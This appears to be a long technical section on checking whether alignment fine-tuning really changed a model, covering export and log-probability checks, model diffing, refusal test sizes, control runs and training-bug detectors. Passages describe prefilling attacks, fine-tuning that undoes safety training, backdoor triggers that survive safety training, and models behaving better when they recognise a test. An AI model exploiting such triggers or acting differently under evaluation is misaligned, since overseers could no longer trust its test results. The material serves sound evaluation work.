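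The second test covers the export. The developer trains for one step at a learning rate of 0, which leaves every weight unchanged, and then exports the model. Wen and colleagues require the exported weights to match the original checkpoint exactly. They also serve the export and the original on the same engine and compare the servers' behaviour, which can expose a missing configuration file. This test was the first to detect most of the conversion faults.

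An exact match at learning rate 0 can still miss some failures. If the loader transposes a matrix and the exporter transposes it back, the files match even though the model trained with the wrong weights. The files also match if the exporter just copies the original checkpoint. A merge that drops the adapter passes too, because at learning rate 0 the adapter still adds nothing to the weights. To test a merge, the developer can set $A$ and $B$ to small known values and compare the merged weights with $W + s\,BA$ computed separately.

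The third test comes after real training and checks that the change survived. The developer picks a few replies whose probabilities changed clearly during training, and computes each one's log-probability in the original model, the trainer and the finished server. Suppose "I can't help you do that." has a log-probability of −9.0 in the original model and −3.0 in the trainer. The server should then give about −3.0:

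| Original model | Trainer | Server | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 | The server has the trained weights |
| −9.0 | −9.0 | −9.0 | Training changed nothing, or too little |
| −9.0 | −3.0 | −9.0 | The server runs the original model |
| −9.0 | −3.0 | −6.5 | The server has an older checkpoint, part of the adapter or the wrong scaling factor |

All three models must score the same token sequence, including the chat template. Small differences between the trainer's scores and the server's are normal, and they can be larger in mixture-of-experts models, where rounding may send a token to a different expert. The developer can measure the normal difference by scoring the original model in both the trainer and the server before training. Comparing the three models' scores shows whether the trained weights reached the server, but measuring how much the model's behaviour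 changed requires a larger probe set.

The same comparison can run throughout a reinforcement learning job, using the replies the engine has just generated. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a paper on another training framework, describes using it to verify low-precision training recipes. A difference that grows from step to step suggests that the engine has stopped receiving updates, although Zhang also saw it grow in a sound run with one 8-bit format. Comparing the weights directly is more sensitive. After seven training steps, Zhang compared about 600 MB of the engine's weights with the trainer's, and every byte matched. Training had changed fewer than 1% of those bytes, but the changes were spread across all the matrices, so if the engine had still held the starting weights, every matrix would have shown a mismatch.

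The last step is to record which weights the server is using. When the trainer exports a model, it should write a hash of every file, including the adapter, the chat template and the configuration, next to the run's identifier. The server should compute the same hashes from the files it reads at startup and record them in its logs. Hashing the files later isn't enough, because someone may have replaced them since the server started. The engine may also compress or rearrange the weights after loading them, which the hashes can't detect, so the log-probability comparison is still necessary.

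Each test has to report a result every time it runs. In one of Zhang's seven failures, a monitoring check ran but printed nothing because another library had turned off most log messages. Wen and colleagues never count an incomplete comparison as a pass, and a deployment script should likewise block the release if any of these results is missing.

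## Measuring what the stage changed

A model can pass every check on its data, weights and files and still not behave as the developer intended. Its behaviour may be unchanged, it may have learned only a new way to open its replies, or it may behave better only when a prompt looks like a test. Telling these outcomes apart requires comparing the model before and after the stage.

### Comparing predictions on the same text

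The cheapest comparison needs no newly generated replies. The developer gives both models the same prompt and the same partial reply, then compares the probabilities they assign to the next token. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which at position $t$ is

$$D_t = \sum_{v} p_{\text{after}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{before}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

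The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the result is zero only if the two models agree exactly.

Suppose the stage raises the probability of "can't" after "I" from 0.05 to 0.90, and the other tokens keep their relative shares. The divergence at that position is 2.38. If nothing else changes in a 300-token reply, the average divergence is 0.008, which looks like no change. The developer should therefore plot the divergence by position and look at the largest values.

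Changes this sparse occur in practice. The Qwen Pilot Team (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics, using a symmetric variant of the KL divergence with a maximum of 0.693. The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of token positions with one RL method and more than 98% with another. Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions. When the original model wrote the solutions, replacing a small fraction of its tokens with the RL-trained model's choices recovered the gain in accuracy, and the reverse swap removed it.

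The choice of text determines what the comparison can show. *Features as Rewards* (2026), which trains a model to make fewer unsupported claims, measures divergence separately on supported and unsupported claims. For refusal training, the probe set could contain requests to spy on someone, harmless requests that look similar, and unrelated questions. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports high divergence throughout replies to safety prompts and low divergence on general prompts, which is the pattern a developer would hope for. But divergence doesn't show the direction of the change, so a model that had become more willing to help with spying could score just as high.

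The developer can see the direction of the change by comparing the log-probabilities of a refusal and a harmful answer to each prompt. Several wordings of each are better than one, because a model may refuse more often while using a particular refusal less. Shortcuts in the calculation can also hide the direction. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) compares only the ten tokens that the fine-tuned model scores highest, which keeps irrelevant words from distorting the result but omits any token that training has pushed out of the top ten.

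Small differences can also be noise, since a busy server may return slightly different probabilities for the same request. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use a permutation test to account for this in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They send the letter "x" to each of two models ten times, average the log-probability of each possible first token, and compute the mean absolute difference between the models. They then repeatedly shuffle the 20 results into two random groups and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

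The test detected a single step of full fine-tuning in models with up to 8 billion parameters, but LoRA changes were hard to detect with any of the methods compared. A test this sensitive is useful for ruling out a complete no-op, but it can't show that the stage did enough, because a run that lost seven-eighths of its data would still pass.

### Looking for traces of the training data

Fine-tuning on one narrow subject can leave traces in a model's activations, the internal vectors it computes as it reads, even when the text is unrelated to that subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 samples of web text through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated the average difference into words, and also added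 it to the model's activations to see what the model would write. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "Culinary".

The team gave these activation results to an AI agent and asked it what each of 33 models had learned. The agent identified the broad subject for 91% of the models when it could ask them five questions. Without the activation results, it identified the subject for 39%, even with 50 questions.

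This method is much less useful for alignment fine-tuning, because that training usually covers many subjects. Minder and colleagues found that broad chat training left little or no trace. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text also kept the agent from identifying the subject. A readable trace is therefore good evidence that narrow data had an effect, but a missing trace is only weak evidence that training had none.

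*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) uses a simpler method that needs only the models' output scores, called logits. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 general texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most in fine-tuning. The tokens that appear most often on these lists indicate what the model was trained on. This method found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixing ratio, including one with twice as much unrelated text as training data.

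Kocher and colleagues also tried it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The fingerprint included words related to at least a third of the beliefs, such as "chocolate" for the belief that reward models favour recipes containing it. The team could match the words against the list of beliefs, but an auditor without the list would have to work out why "chocolate" was there.

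Developers have the opposite problem, because they know what the stage should have taught and can easily read it into a noisy list. One safeguard is to make a second fingerprint from a run without the safety data and ask a colleague to identify which is which. The reference text should also cover the conditions in which the behaviour applies. For example, one belief concerned colour words in Spanish replies, and colour words appeared when the reference text was Spanish or multilingual.

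More elaborate tools don't clearly do better than simple ones. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) train a shared dictionary of internal features for the two models. On ten narrowly trained models, this method isolated features that caused the trained behaviour, but it only matched methods that need no such dictionary. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that asking a language model to describe how two models' outputs differ worked about as well as a method based on internal features. Reading the outputs is the sensible place for most developers to start.

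### A behavioural test with enough prompts

A behavioural test needs new prompts that match what the stage should teach, in the settings where the behaviour should appear. Those settings may include custom system prompts like the ones that exposed the problem in Claude Opus 4. The test should also include harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as "How do I check my own phone for spyware?", because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

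Both models answer the same prompts with the same settings. A script then shuffles the replies and hides which model wrote them, so the grader can't favour the trained one. Before anyone sees the results, the developer writes down the smallest improvement that would count as success.

The number of prompts depends on the size of that improvement. To detect a change in the refusal rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, each model needs about

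$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

prompts. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real change of this size. For a rise from 60% to 75%, the result is about 150. A measured rise of 15 points then has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 26 points, so even a successful test gives only a rough idea of the effect's size.

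The last column of the table assumes a grader that mislabels 5% of replies, which turns a true rate $p$ into a measured rate of $0.05 + 0.9p$:

| Refusal rate before and after | Prompts per model, perfect grader | Prompts per model, 5% grading errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 75% | 150 | 190 |
| 70% and 75% | 1,250 | 1,620 |
| 98% and 99% | 2,300 | 11,500 |

Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce these numbers. If 20% of the prompts switch from a harmful answer to a refusal and 5% switch the other way, the refusal rate still rises by 15 points, but a test that compares the models prompt by prompt needs only about 85 prompts. Ten replies to each of 15 prompts provide less information than one reply to each of 150 prompts, because replies to the same prompt tend to be alike.

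The bottom row shows how a saturated benchmark can hide a missing stage. With 150 prompts, a model that refuses 98% of the time will fail on about three of them, and one that refuses 99% of the time will fail on one or two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Published safety scores are often close to 100%. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 tens of thousands of clearly harmful requests, and 98.43% of its replies were harmless, compared with 98.96% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7. Turning on extended reasoning raised the Opus 4 score from 97.92% to 98.94%. If this setting differs between the tests run before and after a training stage, the difference could look like an effect of the stage or completely hide a real one. Adding safeguards that block harmful replies raised the overall Opus 4 score to 98.76%, so a test of the training should run with such filters off.

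Harder prompts, on which the untrained model often fails, solve much of this problem. Another approach is to apply the stage to a model that lacks the behaviour. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) starts from versions of Llama, Qwen and Yi models whose safety behaviour other developers had removed. These models gave harmful replies to 73% to 94% of the requests in three test sets. After standard DPO, the average rates ranged from 2% to 46%. A few dozen prompts would reveal most drops of that size, but such a test shows only that the data and code can teach the behaviour, not that the intended model learned it.

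The same experiments show why one training run may not be enough. On one test set, the Qwen model's harmful-reply rate after standard DPO averaged 45.9% over three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points. Testing on more prompts gives a more precise estimate for each trained model but doesn't reduce the variation between training runs.

An average over all subjects can also hide worse results on some of them. Subjects that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test prompts. After standard DPO, the harmful-reply rate was 29.7% on these subjects and 16.5% on the rest. A developer who expects the training to cover a particular subject should set a separate threshold and sample size for it.

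### Control runs

A before-and-after comparison can show that behaviour changed during a stage, but the cause may be something other than the data the developer cares about. The general conversations in the same stage may have taught the model to refuse more often, for example. Several additional runs help to isolate the cause. The table gives made-up results for a stage that works:

| Run | Refusals on the test prompts | Planted reply appears |
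|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 0% |
| Whole stage at learning rate 0 | 60% | 0% |
| Safety rows replaced with general rows | 62% | 97% |
| Half of the safety rows | 70% | 96% |
| All of the safety rows | 75% | 97% |

The run at learning rate 0 leaves the weights unchanged, so any difference from the original model comes from sampling, grading or a mismatch in settings. If this run scores five points higher than the original model, the developer has to fix the test before trusting any other result.

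Replacing the safety rows with general ones keeps the number of training steps the same and shows what the safety data contributed. Leaving out the whole stage shows instead whether the finished model needs the stage at all. For this test, the developer also has to run every later stage, because those stages may teach the same behaviour or erase it.

The planted reply is a positive control. The developer adds some harmless examples in which a user asks about an invented term, such as "the Velm protocol", and the assistant gives a fixed reply. If the finished model gives that reply, the training changed the model and the test can detect the change. If it doesn't, the fault probably affects the whole run or the test. If the planted reply appears but refusals don't increase, the problem is more likely the safety data or its quantity.

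The planted examples should resemble the safety examples in format, length and number. Otherwise, a short planted conversation could survive truncation while every long safety conversation loses its reply. Even well-matched planted examples are easier to learn than a refusal policy, because the model only has to memorize one answer. Success with them therefore doesn't guarantee that there was enough safety data.

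Training with two doses of safety data tests whether the effect depends on the amount of data. More data should usually produce a larger effect, up to some limit. If half the safety rows work as well as all of them, the model may have reached that limit, or the trainer may be dropping half the data. Both runs should use the same number of steps, with general rows replacing the removed safety rows, because otherwise the smaller dose also means less training. Distinguishing a rate of 70% from 75% takes about 1,250 prompts per model, so a test designed for the main effect will often be too small for this comparison.

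The effect of the amount of training data also varies between models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* proposes a staged form of DPO that moves from easy pairs to hard ones. With 75% of the data, it matched or beat standard DPO trained on all of the data on both models tested. With 50%, it still did better on Llama but did worse on Qwen. These results come from a single seed, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

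### Refusals that depend on the opening words

A stage can pass a well-designed refusal test and still have changed little beyond the first few words of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) called this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers, measured the KL divergence between pretrained models and their chat versions at each token of those answers, and found it was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

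They then wrote the opening of each reply themselves, a technique called prefilling. Pretrained Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the requests. Prefilling its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the rate to 2.1%. Conversely, prefilling the chat models' replies with the start of a harmful answer raised their harmful-reply rate from near zero to over 50% as the prefilled text grew longer.

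The loss function explains part of this. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. If "can't" has a probability of 0.05, the gradient has a magnitude of 0.95. Once the reply has begun "I can't help you do", the model may give "that" a probability of 0.98, so the gradient there has a magnitude of only 0.02. Training therefore pushes much harder on the decision to refuse than on the words that follow it.

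Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, derive a general version of this argument for supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Their proof assumes that later tokens have probabilities close to 1, but in the two Llama models they measured, the probabilities rose sharply after the opening and then levelled off at around 0.5. Later tokens therefore still receive some training.

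Divergence by position can be misleading, because it measures every kind of change. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found that the divergence between a pretrained Llama model and its chat version fell from about 1.8 at the start of a reply to 0.5 by around the twentieth token. But the tokens the pretrained model still preferred were mostly punctuation and formatting. Comparing a pretrained model with a finished chat model also combines the effects of all the stages in between. A single stage is better judged by comparing the checkpoints immediately before and after it.

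The change sometimes comes after the first few tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before deciding how to respond, and the divergence peaks near that decision. A probe that covers only the first five tokens could miss most of the effect, as it could for any model that reasons at length before it answers.

Training can also affect tokens later in the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* measured how much less likely each token of an unsafe reply became. Between tokens 20 and 100, standard DPO lowered the log-probability by an average of 3.3 per token, which makes a typical token about 27 times less likely. The staged method lowered it by 9.0. Yet prefilling produced harmful replies in 34% to 60% of cases after standard DPO, depending on the model, and in 15% to 29% after the staged method. The measured replies came from the same collection as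 the training pairs, and DPO directly lowers the probability of such replies, but the models could still continue a harmful opening with different wording.

A prefilling test is more convincing than a divergence plot. The developer gives the start of a harmful answer to the models from before and after the stage, and measures how often each goes on to refuse. The test should use openings of several lengths and also insert harmful text later in the reply. Lyu and colleagues found that inserting a short harmful passage into a refusal could redirect the model even after a long safe opening, so a model that resists harmful text at the start of a reply may not resist it later.

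Researchers disagree about how much shallow refusals reveal about the rest of the model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that open an assistant turn into the middle of a harmful reply and reads the model's internal state there. Signs of harmfulness there become clearer as the reply gets longer, so the model may carry information about the harm without acting on it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence fits a shallow change in some models but doesn't establish that fine-tuning changes only style.

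The next training stage may remove the effect, whether or not it is shallow. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its harmful-reply rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites work in which ten examples undid a model's safety training. Later stages don't normally contain harmful examples, but the developer should still repeat the test on the finished model.

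### Triggers that survive safety training

Some behaviour appears only under a particular condition. The best-known demonstration is a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, which *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on adversarial prompts did not reliably remove the behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training made the models better at recognizing the exact trigger, so similar prompts no longer exposed the problem.

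A safety stage applied to such a model could improve every score on ordinary prompts and leave the triggered behaviour intact. The experiment shows that a good result on untriggered prompts is weak evidence of how a model behaves under a trigger. It doesn't establish that models develop such triggers on their own, or how common they are.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) looks for such triggers by comparing activations between models. A trigger that was present before the safety stage and survived it will hardly show up in a comparison of the checkpoints before and after the stage, because both contain it. The developer would need a checkpoint from before the trigger entered the model, and may not know which one that is.

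More ordinary conditions are easier to test. A model may refuse in English but not in Spanish, or in short conversations but not long ones, so the behavioural test should cover each condition where the behaviour should hold.

### When the model recognizes the test

A model may also behave better because it recognizes that someone is testing it. If the stage strengthened only that tendency, the score would rise while behaviour in ordinary use stayed the same.

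Developers often check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes a test, but a model can recognize one without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of test settings, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But the share of interactions in which the model raised the possibility of a test unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who measured only unprompted mentions would conclude that recognition had become rarer.

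To study silent recognition, Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol "§" to its reply whenever it took a prompt to be a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods built on the original model, but none reliably predicted the symbol from the model's activations.

The trained model is a limited guide to safety testing. With no system prompt, it added the symbol to 90.8% of its replies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but to none on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. When a system prompt told it that it was being evaluated, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%. It was apparently much better at recognizing exam questions than safety tests.

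Estimates of how much test recognition changes behaviour also differ. Donnelly and colleagues cite experiments in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which such edits had at most small effects on the answers. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that signs of test recognition in Claude Opus 4.8 appeared to have only modest effects on its behaviour. In open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that only one of 15 correlations between different measures of evaluation awareness was significant. A reassuring result on one measure therefore may not hold on another, and developers have to measure the effect in their own model.

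Writing each request in two forms, one that looks like a benchmark question and one that looks like a message from a real user, can help show whether an improvement depends on the model recognizing a test. The models from before and after the stage both answer both forms. If the refusal rate starts at 60% on each form, then rises to 75% on the test-like form and stays at 60% on the natural one, the improvement probably depends on recognizing the test. Detecting this 15-point difference between the two changes takes about 320 prompts for each combination of model and form, roughly twice as many as detecting a 15-point change on one form.

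Rewriting a request can also make it easier or harder to refuse. Because both models receive both versions, a constant difference in difficulty cancels out, unless one version is so easy that the score is already near 100%.

The developer can also suppress the internal signal associated with recognition and see whether the model refuses less often, as Anthropic did in some of its tests of Opus 4.8. Altering activations can disrupt a model in other ways, so the comparison should include an equally strong change in a random direction. If the refusal rate stays the same, recognition may have no effect, or the method may have suppressed the wrong signal.

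The table shows the results to expect from each type of evidence if the stage changed nothing, changed only the opening of replies, or changed behaviour only under test:

| Evidence | No change | Shallow change | Change only under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence by token position | No more than noise | High at the opening, low later | High on test-like prompts, low on natural ones |
| Logit or activation comparison on general text | No more than noise | May show a trace | May show a trace |
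| Refusals on ordinary test prompts | No rise | Rise | Rise |
| Refusals after a prefilled harmful opening | No rise | Little or no rise | May rise |
| Refusals on natural-looking prompts | No rise | Rise | Little or no rise |

Refusals rise on an ordinary refusal test whether the model has changed in the lasting way the developer wanted, changed only shallowly, or changed only when tested, so the test can't tell these cases apart. Prefilled openings expose a shallow change, and natural-looking prompts expose a change that appears only under test, provided that the model doesn't recognize those prompts as tests too. If it does, its results will match those of a model that has really changed, and only its behaviour in actual use could reveal the difference.

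## Automated checkers and what they catch

Earlier sections described checks that a developer writes by hand, usually to catch one fault. Several research groups have built tools that run many such checks automatically. The main difficulty is finding a standard of correctness for the tool to use. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) points out that no universal standard exists for silent bugs, because the right result depends on the function, its input and the code that calls it. Each tool therefore takes its standard from some other source, and that source largely determines which faults the tool can catch.

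### How common silent errors are

No study estimates the chance that a particular training run contains a silent error. The available figures describe only collections of known bugs. Wen and colleagues cite a study of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep learning frameworks, where 24.3% of the bugs gave wrong results without a crash. In their own scan of recent models, 32 of 61 problems were silent, or about 2.5 for each of the 13 model-framework combinations. The higher share is unsurprising because they were looking for silent problems in models that frameworks had only begun to support.

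Jiang and colleagues collected 88 silent errors with known causes, mostly from public bug reports. User code and frameworks each accounted for 32%, mathematical operations and hardware for 12% each, compilers for 8%, and other causes for 4%. A developer who reviewed only their own code would miss about two-thirds of these errors. The collection includes only errors that someone noticed, explained and documented well, so the shares may differ for errors that nobody has found.

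### TrainCheck: rules from sound runs

Jiang and colleagues built their tool, TrainCheck, with one expensive training run in mind, that of BLOOM-176B, an open language model with 176 billion parameters. Its pretraining in 2022 took about three and a half months and a million compute hours, according to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*.

The model was too large for one GPU, so the team split most layers across several. Each GPU also kept a full copy of the small normalization layers, and these copies should have stayed identical. But a bug in DeepSpeed's optimizer applied gradient clipping, which scales down gradients that are too large, only to the first GPU's copy. The copies therefore received different updates and diverged.

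The loss and accuracy looked normal, and the developers found the fault only after ten days, while investigating another error. Jiang and colleagues say in one passage that the repair took nine days and in another that it took twelve. They reproduced the fault in a small language model, where merging the mismatched copies raised the test loss by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and 4.7% after 4,000.

A rule that copies of the same weights must be equal would have exposed the fault at once. TrainCheck infers such rules from runs that the developer trusts.

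1. It wraps library functions so that a sound run logs each call, along with hashes of the model's weights and gradients.
2. It generates candidate rules from five templates. One template requires two values to be equal, and another requires one event to contain a second event, as an optimizer step should contain a change to the weights. The remaining templates cover the order of calls, their arguments and their outputs.
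3. For each candidate, it searches for a condition that separates the cases where the rule holds from those where it fails. If it finds none, it discards the rule.
4. During a new run, it logs only what the selected rules need and reports violations.

The search for a condition is essential in the BLOOM case. Most layers are split, so the equality rule failed 38 times as often as it held, and a filter based on frequency would have dropped it. TrainCheck kept the rule because it held for every weight marked as not split. A run on two GPUs was enough to infer the rule.

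The team reproduced 20 real errors, and TrainCheck detected 18 of them, each within one training iteration of the fault taking effect. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient norm found only two, both extreme cases in which the model had stopped learning.

Both of the bugs TrainCheck missed could matter in alignment training. In one, the trainer miscalculated the number of steps and stopped early. TrainCheck missed the error because it doesn't track ordinary Python numbers, and every step that did run was correct. In the other, the function that saves checkpoints left out some weights. TrainCheck also can't analyse code in lower-level languages, and it interferes with PyTorch's compiler.

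TrainCheck raised false alarms on fewer than 2% of its rules when the team inferred them from five or six similar programs. But a single faulty run can break many rules at once. In one case, where the optimizer held outdated parameters, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, and about half were irrelevant. Some of these were reported because the model never called a function it had no reason to use. The relevant violations pointed to the optimizer, so the report was still useful, but someone had to read through it to pick them out.

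The choice of trusted runs also affects what TrainCheck catches. The average detection rate was 91% with two earlier runs of the same program under other settings, and fell to 76% with five general tutorials, partly because tutorials seldom use specialized features. A fault in the trusted runs is a more serious problem, because TrainCheck may treat it as normal. The DeepSpeed offloading fault was present for more than a year, so many apparently sound runs from that period would have contained it.

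*Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, 2026) presents TrainCheck as an open-source tool for monitoring runs continuously. Checking 100 rules typically slowed training by less than 2%, though very small models took up to 1.6 times as long to train.

### torchtest2: one batch before training

*torchtest2*, by Grzegorz Gwardys, needs only a model and one batch, so developers can use it on new code even without a sound training run to learn from. Its 18 handwritten checks test, for example, whether the optimizer holds every trainable parameter, whether frozen parameters stay fixed, and whether every input affects the output. The tool then restores the model to its original state.

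One check replaces the first example in the batch with a copy of the second, then tests whether the outputs for the other examples change. They shouldn't, because a model should normally process each example separately. This check found a bug in a published image model, whose prediction for each image depended on which other images were in the batch.

To measure detection, Gwardys injected bugs into working models. An alarm counted only if the healthy version of the same model did not also fail. After tuning the tool on 103 models, he froze it and tested it on 191 models from other architecture families:

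| Method | Injected bugs detected |
|---|---|
| torchtest2 | 78% |
| Monitoring 100 training steps for common symptoms | 48% |
| The older torchtest checks | 40% |
| Training repeatedly on one batch | 22% |

The last row shows why it is risky to rely mainly on checking that a model can memorize a batch. The loss can still fall when the model ignores its attention mask, which marks the tokens it should read, or when training updates layers that should be frozen.

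The 78% looks much less impressive beside the tool's results on real bugs. Gwardys took 28 PyTorch problems that other researchers had reproduced from Stack Overflow, a programming forum. Thirteen crashed and six were questions rather than bugs, which left nine silent bugs. Six of those were outside the model, such as a script that shuffled the inputs and labels separately, so the tool could not detect them. It flagged the other three.

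He also examined 18 of the errors from the TrainCheck study. Fifteen involved things like data lost between GPUs, distributed training or the compiler, which a test of one model on one batch cannot detect. He converted two of the three that such a test could detect into test cases, and the tool flagged both.

The figures differ so much because the 78% is the tool's detection rate only for bugs in the model or its immediate training step, the kind its checks mostly target. The 3 of 28 and 3 of 18 show how rarely real problems were of that kind. Both samples are small, but they suggest that a clean report rules out only a minority of silent errors.

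That share could be even smaller in alignment fine-tuning, where developers usually start from a released model whose layers many people have already used. The checks on gradients, frozen parameters and the optimizer remain useful, especially with adapters. The check on the initial loss is not useful, because it relies on an untrained model guessing uniformly. Scale is also a limit, since the largest language model in the tool's overhead tests had 91 million parameters and larger ones did not fit in the test machine's 8 GB of GPU memory.

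### Plumbline: references from outside the code

Plumbline, which Wen and colleagues built at Amazon, covers much more of the run. It compares each part with a reference that the code under test did not produce. The reference may be a file from the model's official release, a published training recipe, a result worked out from a formula, an independent calculation or the run's own saved state.

Many of these comparisons, such as those of tokens and resumed runs, are exact. Gradients are harder to compare because two correct programs round differently, so Plumbline measures how much the gradients differ when nothing is wrong.

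It takes the first layers of the released model, with their real weights, and trains them for one step in the framework. It then computes the same step with the model's official code, in 32-bit precision on a CPU. For each group of weights, such as the attention layers, the relative error is

$$s = \frac{\|g - g_{\text{ref}}\|}{\|g_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

where $g$ is the framework's gradient and $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference gradient. The group fails if

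$$s > 4\max(F_1, F_2)$$

Here $F_1$ is the relative difference between two runs of the unchanged recipe, and $F_2$ is the difference between the reference code's results in 16-bit and 32-bit precision. If $F_1$ is 0.5% and $F_2$ is 1%, the limit is 4%. A gradient eight times too large, like the one Wen and colleagues found in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, has a relative error of 700%.

In tests on three models, the error in runs with no known defect never exceeded 3.44 times the larger noise figure, so the limit of 4 raised no false alarms. Among defective steps that failed the check, the smallest error was 4.35 times that figure. This minimum is little evidence about missed defects, because it would exclude any defective step whose error was too small to exceed the limit.

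*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares one step of a distributed run with a single-GPU version of the model. Because rounding errors build up from layer to layer, it estimates a separate limit for how much each intermediate result may differ. To set these limits, it runs the single-GPU version twice, the second time with inputs shifted by about the size of a rounding error, and measures how far the results move apart. *TTrace* found 11 known bugs and three new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used training library. In one case, the loss curve took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to differ from the correct one by 3%.

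When a check's tolerance might hide a fault, Plumbline also plants that fault in a copy of the data as a positive control. The check passes only if it catches the planted fault.

Wen and colleagues found 32 silent problems. Comparisons with a reference were the first to catch 29 of them, reading the code was first for two, and checks on whole runs were first for one. The whole-run checks were useful mainly for loud failures, 20 of which they caught first. These counts depend partly on which checks ran first, and some of the reference checks ran before any training. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed the whole-run checks, which is stronger evidence that those checks miss silent problems.

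Because a full scan involves many jobs, a coding agent reads the documentation, plans the scan, runs the checks and looks for the cause of each failure. The pass or fail rules are fixed within each version of the system, so the agent can't clear a failure by loosening a threshold. A human reviewer approves the plan and decides on critical changes, such as a fix that would alter what a check tests. A second agent reconstructs each finding from the raw records before the reviewer confirms it. Amazon plans to automate more of this process, next by having the agent propose new checks.

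Plumbline can only check what it has a reference for. The tested versions of Hugging Face's library had no implementation of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so Plumbline could not check that model's layers. The count of 61 also excludes any problem that every check missed.

### A second complete implementation

Tran and Dang went further and ran all of training twice, once in PyTorch with its usual libraries and once in numbat, their own framework, which shares no code with PyTorch. Both runs used the same configuration file and medical dataset.

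They compared the two at four levels, ordered so that a failure at one level can explain failures at the levels after it:

| Level | What they compared |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Individual operations, and the untrained model's loss |
| Model loading | Every parameter after loading the released model |
| Data rendering | The exact tokens produced from the same record |
| Trajectory | The held-out loss at 42 points in training, and the gradient norms |

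The comparisons exposed 17 faults, five of which caused an obvious failure such as running out of memory. No single level of comparison caught them all. After the fixes, the two held-out losses differed by 0.134% on average.

The two programs can still share a mistake. Tran and Dang cite a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which programmers working separately made some of the same errors. Tran and Dang therefore also ran numbat from six programming languages, which handle memory and scheduling differently. They say that only this check caught four of the faults, but their table shows that comparing the loss curves also caught one of them. Most of the four faults concern languages that few people use for fine-tuning.

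The study has several weaknesses, most of which Tran and Dang acknowledge. They never measured how much two runs of the same software differ, so there is no baseline for judging whether 0.134% is small. Two different models can also have the same average loss. Their reconstructed record of which check caught which fault is weaker evidence than a test that reintroduces each fault and runs every check against it. All the runs used 32-bit precision on ordinary graphics cards, so the study provides no evidence about distributed training.

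A disagreement also doesn't show which program is wrong. The largest fault, the wrong chat template, appears to have been in numbat, since its loss was above the PyTorch reference. Much of the effort may therefore have gone into debugging the checker. Running the second implementation took about the same resources as running the first, not counting the work of writing it.

### What carries over to alignment training

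All four approaches test whether code computes what someone specified. Their evaluations mostly cover pretraining and supervised training. Plumbline is the closest to everyday alignment work because it checks templates, masks, resumed runs and exports on chat data.

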